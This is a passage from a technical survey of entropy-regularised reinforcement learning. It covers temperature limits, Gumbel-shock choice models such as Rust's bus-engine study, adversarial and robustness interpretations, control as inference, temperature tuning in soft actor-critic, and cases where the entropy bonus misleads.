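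The theorem implies that no optimal action loses all its probability as the temperature falls to zero. Each later choice between two actions adds at most log 2 to the discounted entropy, so h lies between 0 and 10 log 2 when γ = 0.9. Discounting reduces a difference of 10 log 2 in the next state to 9 log 2, so the odds between two optimal actions are at most 2⁹, or 512 to 1. Every optimal action therefore keeps a probability of at least 1/513, or about 0.2 per cent. The same bound holds for a KL penalty with a uniform reference.

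Three states are enough to reach that extreme if one action leads to a state where both actions remain optimal forever and the other leads to a state where only one action is ever optimal. On a graph, a probability of 0.998 would look like certainty. Estimation errors may also have contributed, because the Gibbs formula divides them by τ and can turn a small error into a nearly deterministic choice. Either way, the test supports the claim that the two limits differ, but not that the single-temperature limit discards optimal actions. With γ = 0.99, the distinction between discarding an optimal action and almost never choosing it would hardly matter in practice, since the odds could be as high as 2⁹⁹.

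### Continuous states and actions

The convergence proof relies on the process being finite. With continuous states or actions, a sequence of policies need not have a convergent subsequence, so there may be no limit to compare with other optimal policies. Convergence of the values does not guarantee convergence of the policies, because the errors in the values can be of order τ, and the Gibbs formula divides them by τ.

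Even a proof that visit frequencies converge would not show that the policies converge, as Jhaveri and colleagues point out. These frequencies describe states and actions jointly, whereas a policy describes the action in each state. For instance, let the state be a number spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and let the nth policy take the action, 0 or 1, that equals the state's nth binary digit. As n grows, the two actions become equally frequent within every interval of states, so the joint frequencies converge to those of a policy that chooses by a fair coin flip. But in almost every state, the policy keeps switching between the two actions and never converges. No one has shown whether soft-optimal policies in continuous processes can behave like this.

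With two temperatures, Jhaveri and colleagues prove convergence in continuous processes, provided that the set of best soft actions has reference probability at least some fixed ρ > 0 in every state and at every temperature. For continuous actions the convergence is weak, meaning that the average of every bounded continuous function of the action converges.

The condition is easy to meet with finitely many actions but very hard to meet with a continuum. A smooth reward with a single peak violates it under a uniform reference, because the best action is a single point with probability zero. The Gibbs policy still converges in that case, by narrowing around the peak, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

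### The distribution of returns

All optimal policies have the same expected return, but the variance of their returns can differ. In one of Jhaveri and colleagues' test processes, with γ = 1/2, a state offers two optimal actions. One yields a return of exactly 2, and the other yields 0 or 4 with equal probability. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, its expected return from that state is still 2, but the variance is 4p. The rule for breaking ties therefore determines how much risk the agent takes. An entropy bonus doesn't account for that risk, because it rewards unpredictable actions whether or not they make the return unpredictable.

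Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the distribution of returns instead of only its average. With a hard maximum, the estimates may never converge, because tiny changes can make the algorithm switch between tied actions whose return distributions differ. Jhaveri and colleagues prove that the soft iteration converges at any fixed temperature τ > 0. For one measure of distance between distributions, the error after n rounds is at most a constant times nγⁿ, and the constant grows like 1/√τ as τ falls.

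Two temperatures, σ and τ, then control which distribution the method approaches. The algorithm first runs the soft iteration at σ and takes the means of the estimated distributions as action values. It forms the Gibbs policy for these values at τ and estimates the return distribution of that fixed policy. With finitely many actions, the result converges to the return distribution of the reference policy restricted to optimal actions. The theorem does not specify how low the temperatures must be for a given accuracy.

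The test ran 1,000 rounds of each stage and computed the values at five temperatures from 0.1 down to 10⁻⁹. The two-temperature method sampled actions at the square root of each of these temperatures. Its estimates approached the intended distribution in both 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. With a single temperature, the estimates approached different distributions in 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic.

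Rounding can explain this. Near 2, adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart. Dividing a rounding error of that size by 10⁻⁹ gives 240, so a single rounding can make one of two tied actions practically certain. Dividing it by √(10⁻⁹) gives less than 0.01, which barely affects the policy. With a single temperature, errors in the action values must be much smaller than τ, because the later bonuses that break ties are of order τ. With two temperatures, the higher one makes the effect of those bonuses on the policy negligible, along with that of other small errors.

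### Randomised stopping rules

Policies also converge in some continuous problems where the agent only decides when to stop. Dianetti, Ferrari and Xu (2026), in *Exploratory Optimal Stopping*, describe a randomised rule by the probability that the agent has stopped by each time t. This probability depends on what has happened so far and never falls. Let z be the remaining probability, that the agent is still going. The bonus is τ times

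−∫ e^(−ρt) z log z dt,

where ρ is the discount rate. This quantity is the cumulative residual entropy, not Shannon entropy. It applies the logarithm to the probability of still going instead of the probability density of the stopping time, so it remains well defined when a rule stops with positive probability at a single moment.

Since −z log z never exceeds 1/e, the bonus raises the value by at most τ/(ρe). Dianetti and colleagues prove that, along some sequence of temperatures falling to zero, the randomised rules converge to an optimal one. If the optimal stopping time is unique, the rules converge along every such sequence, and the limit stops at that time with probability one. The convergence is again weak, so it holds for averages over times and random outcomes rather than on every path. In one dimension, with enough noise and mild conditions on the payoffs, the optimal time is unique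 if the net rate of gain from waiting strictly increases with the state and crosses zero.

With this entropy, the agent can also recover an optimal stopping time without lowering the temperature. The randomised rule is equivalent to drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and stopping once z falls to u. Because −z log z is the integral of −log u − 1 from 0 to z, an agent that drew u receives the bonus at the rate τ(−log u − 1) while it waits. That rate is zero at u = 1/e, so an agent with this draw faces the original problem. Dianetti and colleagues show that, at any temperature, the earliest optimal stopping time is the moment when the probability of having stopped reaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent.

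When several stopping times are optimal, the same payments determine which one is chosen as the temperature falls. They make waiting slightly worse than stopping for draws above 1/e, so these lead to the earliest optimal time, and slightly better for draws below 1/e, which lead to the latest. The limiting rule therefore stops at the earliest optimal time with probability 0.63 and otherwise waits for the latest. Among optimal rules, it has the most residual entropy, because it keeps z at 1/e, where −z log z is largest, between those two times.

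A different entropy would generally select a different rule, and the proof of convergence does not automatically carry over. Dianetti and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the optimal policies converge in an earlier American put model that uses Shannon entropy.

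## Three other derivations of the same formulas

The Gibbs policy and log-sum-exp also arise in three problems with no bonus for randomness, and the temperature means something different in each. In the first, an agent responds to random terms in its payoffs that an observer cannot see. In the second, an agent guards against an adversary who changes its rewards. In the third, a statistician infers which actions an agent probably took, given that it succeeded.

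### Random shocks

Suppose the agent sees a random shock ε(a) for each action before choosing, then takes the action with the largest Q(a) + ε(a). Its choice is deterministic given the shocks, but looks random to an observer who knows only Q.

The probabilities match the Gibbs policy exactly if the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale τ, for which

P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/τ)).

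Its mean is 0.577τ, where 0.577 is Euler's constant, and its standard deviation is 1.28τ. Because the shocks are independent, the probability that every total Q(a) + ε(a) is at most x is a product:

P(max ≤ x) = Π exp(−exp(−(x − Q(a))/τ)) = exp(−exp(−(x − lse(Q))/τ)).

The largest total is therefore a Gumbel variable shifted by lse(Q), and its mean is lse(Q) + 0.577τ. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) gives this proof for τ = 1.

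The density for action a winning with total x is the density of its own total at x times the probability that all the other totals are lower. This product equals exp((Q(a) − lse(Q))/τ) times the density of the maximum at x. The first factor does not depend on x, and the density of the maximum integrates to 1, so the probability that a is chosen is exp((Q(a) − lse(Q))/τ), which is the Gibbs probability p*(a).

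The calculation also shows that the winning total has the same distribution whichever action wins. So the lower an action's value, the larger its average shock when the agent chooses it. For actions worth 1, 0.8 and 0 at τ = 0.5, the average shock is 0.58 when the agent takes the first action and 1.58 when it takes the third. In general, a chosen action's average shock is τ times its surprise, plus 0.577τ. Averaged over all choices, this is the entropy bonus plus 0.577τ.

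In this model the agent has a good reason to value states with many options, because each option brings another shock to choose from.

### Harold Zurcher's buses

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, applied the idea to the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher could keep a bus's engine or replace it for about $8,000 on average. Old engines cost more to run and break down more often.

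Among 37 buses of the same 1975 model, Zurcher replaced engines at between 121,300 and 387,300 miles. A rule based on mileage alone would not produce such a spread. Rust therefore assumed that Zurcher also observed factors missing from the records, and modelled them as Gumbel shocks to the two options.

Let x be the mileage since the last replacement, c(x) the monthly running cost and K the cost of a replacement. If the shocks have mean zero, the values of the two options before the shocks are

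Q(x, keep) = −c(x) + γ E[V(x′)],

Q(x, replace) = −K − c(0) + γ E[V(x″)],

where x′ and x″ are next month's mileages in the two cases. V(x) is the expected value of the better option before Zurcher sees the month's shocks, so

V(x) = τ log( exp(Q(x, keep)/τ) + exp(Q(x, replace)/τ) ).

This is the soft Bellman equation for a repeated choice between two actions. It requires each month's shocks to be independent of earlier ones, because otherwise mileage alone would not be enough to predict the future. That is a strong assumption for engines, whose hidden faults can last longer than a month.

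Rust estimated the costs from ten years of monthly data on 104 buses, using a method called the nested fixed point algorithm. For each candidate cost function, an inner loop solves the Bellman equation and computes the probability of each recorded decision. An outer loop adjusts the costs to maximize the probability of the whole record.

Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead, and concluded that he could clearly reject a monthly discount factor of 0 in favour of 0.9999. The evidence is weaker than that, because the p-value was 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found two types of errors in the original analysis.

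### What choices reveal

An agent that randomises for an entropy bonus and an agent that responds to Gumbel shocks choose each action with the same probability in every state. An observer who sees only states and actions cannot tell them apart, however many choices are observed. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a deterministic strategy looks random to anyone who lacks part of the agent's information. An inspection report for every engine would make Zurcher's decisions predictable if the shocks stood for engine faults, but not if he was randomising.

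Choice data can, however, be evidence against both models. Both imply that, at a given mileage, earlier decisions do not help predict the next one, which is false if hidden faults persist.

Choices do not determine the temperature either, because doubling both the temperature and every reward leaves behaviour unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) therefore sets τ = 1, which measures rewards in units of the temperature. Rust could convert his estimates into dollars because Zurcher supplied the actual cost of replacing an engine.

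Even if the temperature is known, many rewards fit the same policy. An observer can pick any value V(s) for each state and find a reward that produces that policy, as shown in the section on the soft Bellman equation. Suppose an agent usually prefers action A, which leads to state X, to action B, which leads to state Y. Perhaps A gives more immediate reward, or X is a better state to be in. Both explanations fit the choices, but they lead to different predictions if A starts to lead to Y instead.

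This ambiguity is a particular problem for economists, who want to predict behaviour under new conditions, such as a change in the tax on cars. The ambiguity is harmless if the transitions stay the same, because every compatible reward then gives the same policy. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, in which Google Maps inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips. The model had 360 million parameters and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

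For any discount factor, some reward produces the same choices, so we cannot tell from choices alone how far ahead an agent looks. Rust could run his test only because the model restricted the form of the cost function.

Belomestny and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by picking one reward from the compatible set. Their method first estimates the expert's policy from the recorded choices and multiplies the logarithm of its probabilities by τ, which gives the reward for V = 0. It then chooses V to minimize the reward's mean square over the states and actions the expert visits. For a single choice, this subtracts the expected value from every action value. Actions worth 1, 0.8 and 0 at τ = 0.5 come out as 0.149, −0.051 and −0.851, so the differences are correct but the overall level is lost. Over several steps, even the differences between actions in a state can be wrong, because the reward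 also depends on V at the next state.

For the reward it selects, the method is nearly as accurate as possible. If the soft action values have β derivatives and the state has d dimensions, the squared error after N observations falls roughly as

N^(−2β/(2β + d)).

Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent for the easier problem in which V is already known. With β = 2, halving the squared error takes about four times as much data when d = 4 and about sixteen times as much when d = 12. More data makes the estimate of the selected reward more accurate, but does not show that this reward is the expert's real one.

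### An adversary who changes the rewards

In the adversarial derivation, the agent picks a lottery p, and an adversary who knows p then lowers the value of each action a by c(a). A negative c(a) raises the value. The adversary must stay within a budget,

Σ π_ref(a) exp(c(a)/τ) ≤ 1.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that the worst the adversary can do is to impose exactly the KL penalty:

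⟨p, Q⟩ − τ KL(p‖π_ref) = min over allowed c of ⟨p, Q − c⟩.

This follows from the conjugacy between the penalty and its soft value, but a direct proof is short. For any allowed c, let q(a) = π_ref(a) exp(c(a)/τ). These numbers sum to at most 1. The agent's expected loss is

⟨p, c⟩ = τ KL(p‖π_ref) − τ Σ p(a) log( p(a)/q(a) ).

The last sum is never negative, so the loss is at most τ KL(p‖π_ref). It reaches that amount when q = p, which means c(a) = τ log(p(a)/π_ref(a)). The adversary lowers the value of actions that the agent takes more often than the reference policy does, and raises the value of those it takes less often.

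With two actions and a uniform reference, the budget is

exp(c₁/τ) + exp(c₂/τ) ≤ 2.

The adversary cannot lower both values. If it lowers the first by c₁, it must raise the second by at least −τ log(2 − exp(c₁/τ)). It must lower either value by less than τ log 2, because the required increase in the other grows without limit as the reduction approaches τ log 2.

Brekelmans and colleagues plot the allowed changes for actions worth 1.1 and 0.8. When the agent uses the Gibbs policy, the worst changes are as follows.

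| τ | Probability of the first action | Cut to the first value | Increase in the second value | Both values afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.507 | 0.149 | 0.151 | 0.951 |
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.139 | 0.161 | 0.961 |
| 0.1 | 0.953 | 0.064 | 0.236 | 1.036 |

The adversary makes all the actions equally good, whether there are two or more. Under the Gibbs policy, c(a) equals Q(a) minus the soft value, so every action is worth the soft value after the change.

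The agent is then indifferent between all lotteries, but only while the adversary's changes stay fixed. If the agent always took the first action, the adversary could lower that action's value by almost τ log 2. At τ = 1 the agent would get about 0.407 instead of 0.961. The Gibbs policy and the worst-case changes form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

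An agent with the Gibbs policy is therefore guaranteed at least the soft value under any reward change within the budget. The set of allowed changes shrinks as the temperature τ falls. In the limit τ → 0 it contains only increases, so a deterministic agent has no protection against a cut to the value of its chosen action.

With an entropy bonus, the same derivation gives the budget Σ exp(c(a)/τ) ≤ 1, without the reference probabilities. The worst-case change is c(a) = τ log p(a), which is never positive, so the adversary never lowers a value. Leaving the rewards unchanged would exceed the budget, since every term would equal 1. Brekelmans and colleagues conclude that the KL version is the right one for studying robustness, although both versions give the same policy for a single choice. With entropy, the set of allowed changes also shrinks as τ rises, the reverse of what happens with KL.

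### Robustness to changed transitions

Eysenbach and Levine, in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove the entropy version of the reward result over many steps and then extend it to changes in the transitions. They consider T steps with positive rewards and τ = 1. An agent trains with transition probabilities P but has to act under others, P̃. Training uses a pessimistic version of the reward,

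r̄(s, a) = (1/T) log R(s, a) + H(P(· | s, a)).

The logarithm makes low rewards count heavily. The entropy term favours states where the next state is already hard to predict, which are harder for an adversary to exploit.

Let J be the expected sum of r̄ and the policy's entropy under the original transitions. To measure the difference between P and P̃, add up P/P̃ over all actions and next states in each visited state, take the logarithm, and sum over the steps. If the average of this measure is at most ε, the expected total reward under P̃ is at least

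T exp(J − ε).

The printed theorem wrongly omits ε from this bound. With one state, one step, a reward of 1 and two equally likely actions, the printed bound would guarantee 2, but the reward and the entropy bonus total only 1.693. For a fixed ε the main conclusion still holds, because the policy that maximises J also maximises a lower bound on the worst-case reward. An extra unit of policy entropy that doesn't reduce the reward offsets an extra unit of ε.

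The guarantee can be very weak. Suppose there are 100 states and the transitions are almost deterministic, but every possible transition has positive probability. For an agent that acts uniformly at random for ten steps, the bound is too low by a factor of at least about 10²⁰, even if the transitions do not change. Another limitation is that the guarantee applies to an agent trained on r̄, not on the reward that the designer cares about.

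The experiments are more encouraging. In one, a simulated robot learned to put a peg in a hole, and Eysenbach and Levine then searched for the worst way to move the hole. Soft actor-critic and an ordinary algorithm both succeeded nearly every time when the shifts were small, but only soft actor-critic still succeeded when the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres. In another experiment, soft actor-critic often pushed a puck around an obstacle that was absent during training, because it had learned many routes to the goal. The theorem does not cover an obstacle that blocks a previously possible move, since P/P̃ is then infinite. In a test of different temperatures, only the highest protected against larger disturbances. The next section covers the drawbacks such robustness can have.

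*Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives each state its own set of possible rewards, fixed in advance. In Eysenbach and Levine's version, the set depends on how often the policy visits each state. With fixed sets, the soft Bellman equation becomes the Bellman equation of a standard robust decision process, in which the adversary picks the worst reward separately in each state.

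Jiralerspong and colleagues apply this to designing proteins one amino acid at a time. The agent's reward comes from a model's prediction of how good the finished protein is, which may be wrong. They divide the possible error among the steps that build the protein. With an entropy bonus, the set of possible rewards never contains the prediction, and the discrepancy grows with every step. For a protein of 237 amino acids, each of 20 possible types, the worst case lies 710τ above the prediction if all proteins have the same predicted score. A KL penalty with a uniform reference avoids this because its set always contains the prediction.

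The algorithm mixes the entropy bonus with a KL penalty. On the longest protein task, the best mixture gave the penalty a weight of 0.25 and scored 2.95, compared with 2.44 for entropy alone and 2.05 for the penalty alone. The prediction model that supplied the rewards also produced these scores, so they do not test robustness to its errors. The set for the best mixture also does not contain the prediction.

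### Success as evidence

Levine's tutorial derives the formulas from probability theory. Suppose each step succeeds with probability exp(R(s, a)/τ) and otherwise fails. This requires that no reward be positive, which can be ensured by subtracting the largest reward from all of them. Before taking success into account, the agent chooses actions according to π_ref. The tutorial then computes the probability of each action given that every step from now on succeeds.

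Let Q(s, a) be τ times the logarithm of the probability that all remaining steps succeed after action a in state s, and let V(s) be the same quantity before the agent picks an action. The rules of probability give

V(s) = τ log Σ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ),

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + τ log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)/τ).

By Bayes' rule, the probability of action a given success is π_ref(a | s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ), which is the Gibbs policy. If the next state is certain, the second equation reduces to Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + V(s′). In that case, the two equations together form the undiscounted soft Bellman equation with a KL penalty, and each path's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(return/τ).

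When transitions are random, the average over next states is inside the logarithm, whereas the soft Bellman equation has it outside. Take an even lottery between 1 and 0 at τ = 0.5. Its expected value is 0.5, but exact conditioning gives

0.5 × log( (e² + 1)/2 ) = 0.717.

The reason is that success is evidence of good luck. After the designer subtracts 1 from both prizes, the agent succeeds for certain if it wins the lottery and with probability 0.135 if it loses. Given success, the probability that it won rises from 0.5 to 0.881. An agent that plans with these values acts as if it could influence the lottery by trying to succeed. Given a choice between the lottery and a sure 0.6, it takes the lottery with probability 0.56, while the soft Bellman equation gives 0.45.

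The error can be much larger. A 1 per cent chance of winning 10 is worth 0.1 on average, but exact conditioning gives it a value of 7.7 when τ = 0.5. As the temperature τ falls to zero, the error grows and the value of any lottery tends to that of its best possible outcome, however unlikely, so the limit is not the ordinary Bellman equation.

Levine's solution is to approximate the distribution of paths given success, using only distributions that the agent could actually produce. These have the form

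q(path) = P(s₁) Π π(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

where the transition probabilities are the true ones and only the policy π can change. This is a variational approximation, which replaces an exact distribution with the closest member of a simpler family. Here "closest" means having the smallest KL divergence from q to the exact distribution. Minimising it is equivalent to maximising a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability of success,

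E_q[ log P(path, success) − log q(path) ].

The true transition probabilities appear in both terms and cancel. Multiplying what remains by τ gives

E_q Σ [ R(sₜ, aₜ) − τ KL(π(· | sₜ)‖π_ref(· | sₜ)) ],

which is the soft objective. Working backwards from the last step now puts the average over next states outside the logarithm, and the lottery is worth 0.5 again. The difference from 0.717 is τ times the KL divergence from the fair lottery to the lucky one.

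Discounting needs the same repair because Levine's model treats it as a probability of 1 − γ that the process ends after each action. When rewards are never positive, ending early is a favorable outcome. If the next state has value −1, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.5, exact conditioning gives a future value of −0.753, while the variational approximation gives the usual −0.9.

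## Setting the temperature in practice

A temperature means nothing without the units of the reward. To see this, multiply both sides of the soft Bellman equation by a positive number c:

cV(s) = cτ log Σ exp( [ cR(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) cV(s′) ] / (cτ) ).

If V solves the soft Bellman equation for rewards R and temperature τ, then cV solves it for rewards cR and temperature cτ, and the optimal policy is the same in both problems. If the designer multiplies the rewards by c and leaves τ alone, the policy changes as if τ had been divided by c. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) accordingly calls the reward scale the reciprocal of the temperature.

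The effect of a given τ depends on the scale of the rewards. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.5, an agent at the machine that pays 1 for staying and 8 for cashing out will cash out with probability 0.016. If the same payments are recorded as 100 and 800 and τ stays at 0.5, the agent practically never cashes out. If they are recorded as 0.01 and 0.08, the probability is 0.163, almost the same as the 0.165 for an agent that earns no reward.

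### Tuning by a constraint on entropy

*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) lets the designer choose an entropy instead of a temperature. The agent maximises its expected reward on the condition that its average entropy at each step is at least a target H̄. The temperature is the Lagrange multiplier of that condition. For a single choice, duality gives

max { ⟨p, Q⟩ : H(p) ≥ H̄ } = min over τ ≥ 0 of [ lse(Q) − τH̄ ].

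If τ rises slightly, lse(Q) rises by that amount times the entropy of the Gibbs policy, because adjusting the policy adds almost nothing near the optimum. The slope of the bracket is therefore H(p*) − H̄. Stepping against the slope gives the update

τ ← τ − λ [ H(π) − H̄ ],

where λ is a small step size. The temperature rises when the policy is less random than the target and falls when it is more random.

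Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and the target entropy is 0.562, which is the entropy of a policy that chooses them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. At τ = 0.5 the entropy is only 0.365, so an update that adds λ = 0.1 times the shortfall raises τ to 0.520. Repeated updates converge to τ = 0.910. If the rewards are ten times larger, τ converges to 9.10 and the final policy is the same.

For a task with many steps, the soft actor-critic paper works backwards from the last step and derives a separate temperature for each. Its algorithm uses a single temperature and updates it alongside the actor and the critic. Convergence proofs for such alternating updates assume convexity, which neural networks lack, but the method worked well on simulated robot tasks, with five runs each, without a separate temperature search for every task. The paper concludes that this effectively eliminates the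 need for tuning.

The designer still has to choose the target entropy. The usual default is −1 per action dimension. Entropy can be negative for continuous actions, and −1 is the entropy of a uniform choice from an interval of length about 0.37. If the designer measures actions in units ten times smaller, the same behaviour has log 10 more entropy per dimension. The method thus replaces a dependence on the units of the reward with one on the units of the actions.

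Some designers also set a minimum temperature. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) trains an underwater robot to follow pipelines with a target entropy of −1.8 and keeps τ at or above 0.018.

### A budget for the whole trajectory

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, find two faults in this method. One is that the critic learns a mixture of reward and entropy whose proportions depend on τ, so its training target shifts whenever τ changes. They instead train one critic to estimate future reward, Q_r, and another to estimate future entropy, Q_e. The soft action value is then Q_r + τQ_e.

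In the two-state example from the section on the soft Bellman equation, continuing has Q_r = 0.990 and Q_e = 0.258, so its soft value at τ = 0.5 is 1.119. If τ drops to 0.25, the two critics immediately give 1.055 for the same policy. A single critic would still output 1.119 and would need further updates to learn the new value.

The other fault, they argue, is that the usual update looks only at the entropy of the current step. They replace its target with a budget for the discounted entropy of the whole trajectory,

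ρH̄ / (1 − γ),

where ρ is a new setting. They also say that the usual method imposes the same entropy in every state, which is not quite right. The 2018 constraint applies to an average over states, so the agent can be nearly deterministic in one state and very random in another. With ρ = 1, the budget is what an agent would accumulate with an entropy of H̄ at every step. What changes is how much each step counts.

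They added both changes to DSAC-T, a version of soft actor-critic that learns the distribution of returns, and called the result DSAC-E. Each score below is the highest return near the end of training, averaged over five runs. TD3 is a standard algorithm without an entropy bonus.

| Task | TD3 | Soft actor-critic | DSAC-T | DSAC-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,632 | 9,336 | 10,829 | 12,542 |
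| Ant | 6,184 | 6,427 | 7,086 | 8,640 |
| Walker2d | 5,238 | 6,201 | 6,424 | 7,780 |
| Hopper | 3,569 | 2,483 | 3,660 | 3,901 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,633 | 16,573 | 17,025 | 17,904 |
| Swimmer | 134.0 | 140.4 | 137.6 | 149.3 |

Part of the improvement comes from a lower entropy target, which Zhan and colleagues get by raising ρ. They set ρ to 20 on Humanoid and Walker2d and to 1 elsewhere. On Humanoid, raising ρ to 20 in DSAC-T lifts its score from 10,829 to 11,455. Adding separate critics raises the score to 11,786, and then adding the trajectory budget raises it to 12,542. With the same ρ, the advantage over DSAC-T is 9 per cent, compared with 16 per cent in the main comparison.

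With the default H̄, ρ = 20 sets a target entropy of −20 per action dimension, which is the entropy of a uniform distribution over an interval about two billionths long. A learned policy is unlikely to become that precise, so the update probably keeps lowering the temperature towards zero. On Humanoid, the method may therefore work partly as a cooling schedule.

The accompanying theory shows that a smaller budget raises an upper bound on the reward the agent can earn, but this does not guarantee a higher reward.

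### A cooling schedule from thermodynamics

Adamczyk, Rojas and Kulkarni (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula*, derive a schedule for lowering the temperature. Let u = 1/τ, which acts as the scale of the reward. If u changes faster than the policy can adapt, the agent performs worse than the best policy for the current temperature. By analogy with physical systems driven out of equilibrium, the total cost of this lag is approximately

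∫ ζ (du/dt)² dt.

The friction ζ is the sum of the covariances between the reward at one step and the rewards at later steps. It is large when rewards vary a lot and the variations persist.

For a fixed start, end and duration, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that the cost is smallest when √ζ × du/dt is constant. Since u = 1/τ, this means that

dτ/dt = −c τ²/√ζ

for some constant c. The temperature should fall slowly while rewards fluctuate and faster once they settle. The printed pseudocode has an extra factor of τ on the right, so it cools more slowly at low temperatures than the formula in the text.

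Adamczyk and colleagues tested their schedule mainly on Humanoid, with five runs and a version of soft actor-critic that maximises average reward. They compared it with automatic tuning and with fixed temperatures of 0.05 and 0.2. Their schedule, which only lowers the temperature, outperformed automatic tuning, though they report learning curves rather than final scores. Automatic tuning lowered the temperature so quickly that the policy became nearly deterministic, and then had to raise the temperature again.

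Results were similar for cooling speeds between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴, so the speed is easy to choose. The starting temperature still had to be tuned, and the value used, 0.2, was the best of five tried. The derivation also assumes that the policy stays close to optimal as the temperature changes, which is hard to check for a neural network. Results from one robot task don't establish how well the schedule transfers to other tasks.

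### When the bonus misleads

A single temperature, even a well-chosen one, rewards later freedom of choice in every state. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show when this does harm. In their small example, described in the section on the soft Bellman equation, a good state requires a precise action, while a bad state allows any action. At τ = 1, heading for the bad state has the higher soft value, −0.304 compared with −0.603 for the good one.

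With these values, the exact Gibbs policy would still choose the good state 43 per cent of the time. Soft actor-critic uses a bell-shaped distribution squeezed into the allowed range, which fits the narrow target in the good state poorly. Under its learned policies, the good state has a value of −1.696 and the bad state −0.485, and a Gibbs policy with those values would choose the good state 23 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues report that almost all of soft actor-critic's trajectories end in the bad state, so the approximations make it choose the good state considerably less often than the exact policy would.

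The rewards of the two states differ by 2 and their entropies by log 10, so the trap disappears below τ = 2/log 10 (about 0.87), where the good state has the higher soft value. Multiplying every reward by 1.2 at τ = 1 also removes the trap. At lower temperatures, the trap can still occur if the two rewards differ by less than about 2.3τ.

The general construction starts from any policy π that the designer wants to make soft-optimal in a state s. The action values that produce it are V(s) + τ log π(a | s). To create them, the designer inserts an intermediate state before each possible next state s′. There, the actions in an interval of length L₁ lead on to s′, and those in another interval, of length L₂, end the process. The soft value of the intermediate state is

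τ log( L₁ exp(Q₁/τ) + L₂ exp(Q₂/τ) ),

where Q₁ is the value of moving on and Q₂ the value of ending. By changing the lengths, the designer can raise or lower this number without changing Q₁ or Q₂. An agent without a bonus takes no account of the lengths and moves on whenever Q₁ is larger. A small extra reward compensates it for the delay, so its best policy stays the same.

The theorem is stated for every policy π, but the construction can produce any policy only if different actions have different consequences, as a robot's motor commands usually do. If two actions in s have the same reward and lead to the same next state, they also lead to the same intermediate state, so the soft-optimal policy must give them equal probability.

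To test whether such traps arise without being deliberately designed, Zhang and colleagues compared soft actor-critic at τ = 0.2 with PPO without an entropy bonus on six simulated tasks. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle along a track, flying a quadrotor and making a four-legged robot walk. Soft actor-critic learned to fly the quadrotor under simplified dynamics, where it controlled only thrust and pitch, but always failed when it had to control all four rotors under realistic dynamics.

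When the vehicle is about to leave the track, only a narrow range of steering and braking will bring it back. Once it has left, all actions are about equally poor, so the agent can randomise with little loss of reward and collect the entropy bonus. This makes leaving the track look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues trained a second critic without the bonus on the same recorded data, and its highest values were for actions that steer the vehicle back.

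They then changed the algorithm to use the second critic in states where the two disagree strongly. The table gives the mean scores and standard deviations, and higher scores are better.

| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, τ = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Soft actor-critic, automatic τ | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| Soft actor-critic, two critics | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
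| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning, two critics | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

Automatic tuning helped on the vehicle but hurt on the other two tasks, so it did not remove the need for tuning. The second critic raised the mean score on both tasks where the bonus was harmful, which supports the explanation, but the evidence from the vehicle is weak because the runs varied so much. The method has to compare the two critics over the whole range of actions in each state, which is impractical when actions have many dimensions. Zhang and colleagues offer it as a test of their explanation rather than as a new algorithm.

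### When the bonus helps

Soft actor-critic did better than PPO on the other three tasks. In one, a wall stands between the agent and its goal. Moving towards the goal earns immediate reward, so PPO settles in front of the wall, and its policy becomes too narrow to find the way around. The entropy bonus keeps soft actor-critic trying actions near both ends of the wall. In Hopper, a one-legged robot learns to lean further forward than looks best under its current reward estimates. This is risky at that stage of training but leads to faster hopping later. In the third task, swinging up and balancing a two-link arm, PPO also stopped exploring too early.

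The two groups differ in how much room the task leaves for error. The entropy bonus is useful when the agent can recover from a poor action and would otherwise get stuck with a mediocre policy. It is harmful when only a few precise actions work and a mistake leads to a state from which the agent cannot recover. Spreading probability over many actions makes a policy robust to disturbances, but in these tasks it also makes such a mistake more likely.

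Exploration helps mainly while the policy is still approaching the optimum, but a misleading entropy bonus changes the optimum itself. This favours a high temperature early in training and a low one later, though Zhang and colleagues did not test such a schedule on these tasks.

### Language models and the KL penalty

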